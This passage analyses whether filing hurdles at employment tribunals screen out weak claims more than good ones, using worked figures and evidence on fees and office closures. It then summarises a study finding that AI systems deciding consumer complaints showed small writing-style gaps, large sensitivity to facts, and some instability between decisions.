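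Suppose a tribunal has 100 claims, 60 of which are good and worth £5,000 each. A new requirement removes 20 hopeless claims and shortens the wait by two months, which each remaining claimant with a good case values at £200. If two people with good claims also give up, they lose £10,000 and the other 58 gain £11,600. If three give up, they lose £15,000 and the other 57 gain £11,400. The requirement is therefore worthwhile only if it removes about ten hopeless claims for every good one. If people valued the shorter wait at £400, as those without savings might, removing five hopeless claims for every good one would be enough. Savings for the tribunal and employers would lower the required ratio further.

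The earlier hurdles fell far short of this. The office closures deterred about 34 people who would have won the benefit for every 10 who would not have. Tribunal fees seem to have removed strong and weak claims in roughly equal proportions. The fees also freed fewer resources than one might expect. Adams and Prassl found that spending on the tribunals fell by 18% in a year when cases fell by 65%. The Ministry of Justice concluded that the tribunals had become more efficient, but it based this on the lighter caseload, not on faster decisions.

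A duty to check citations might do better, because it places no burden on people who cite no cases, and Pivot found both weak claims and invented citations among dependent users. But it may not stop people who sign without checking. The same test could settle this. If the Commission's success rate rises while the number of successful claims holds steady, the rules are removing weak claims. If both fall, the rules are having the same effect as tribunal fees.

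### When software reads the claim

Institutions can also shorten the queue by using AI to decide cases faster, but the software may favour people who write well. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. AI models were told to keep every fact while rewriting each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, such as that of a young rural person with little education or an older, well-off graduate. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

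On average, people whose writing style sounded older, better educated or wealthier did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point. In a larger sample that included earlier, exploratory data, the biggest gap was 0.84 percentage points. Because the system paid on only about one complaint in ten, that gap means people who wrote in a lower-status style were about 8% less likely to be paid.

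Facts mattered far more than writing style. When Priest compared complaints edited to include a documented bank error with versions that blamed the customer, the share receiving money differed by 91.5 percentage points in one system. An unassisted claimant therefore loses little by writing plainly but a great deal by leaving out the bank statement that proves the error. The main experiment could not measure that loss because every style started from the same facts, whereas real complainants differ in which facts they think to include.

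Individual decisions were less stable than the averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites had altered a fact by mistake, but the instability remained when Priest excluded the rewrites that outside checkers had flagged. If an institution lets people complain again, someone with a chatbot can send a reworded version in a minute, while someone without help is more likely to accept the first answer.

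In one system, rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision cut the education gap by 94% and the income gap by 87%. In another, it reversed two of the gaps. It did not reliably make individual decisions more stable in either system. An agency would have to test the remedy on its own software before relying on it. For people who have no help, software that asks for missing documents before deciding would probably be more useful than software that ignores their grammar.
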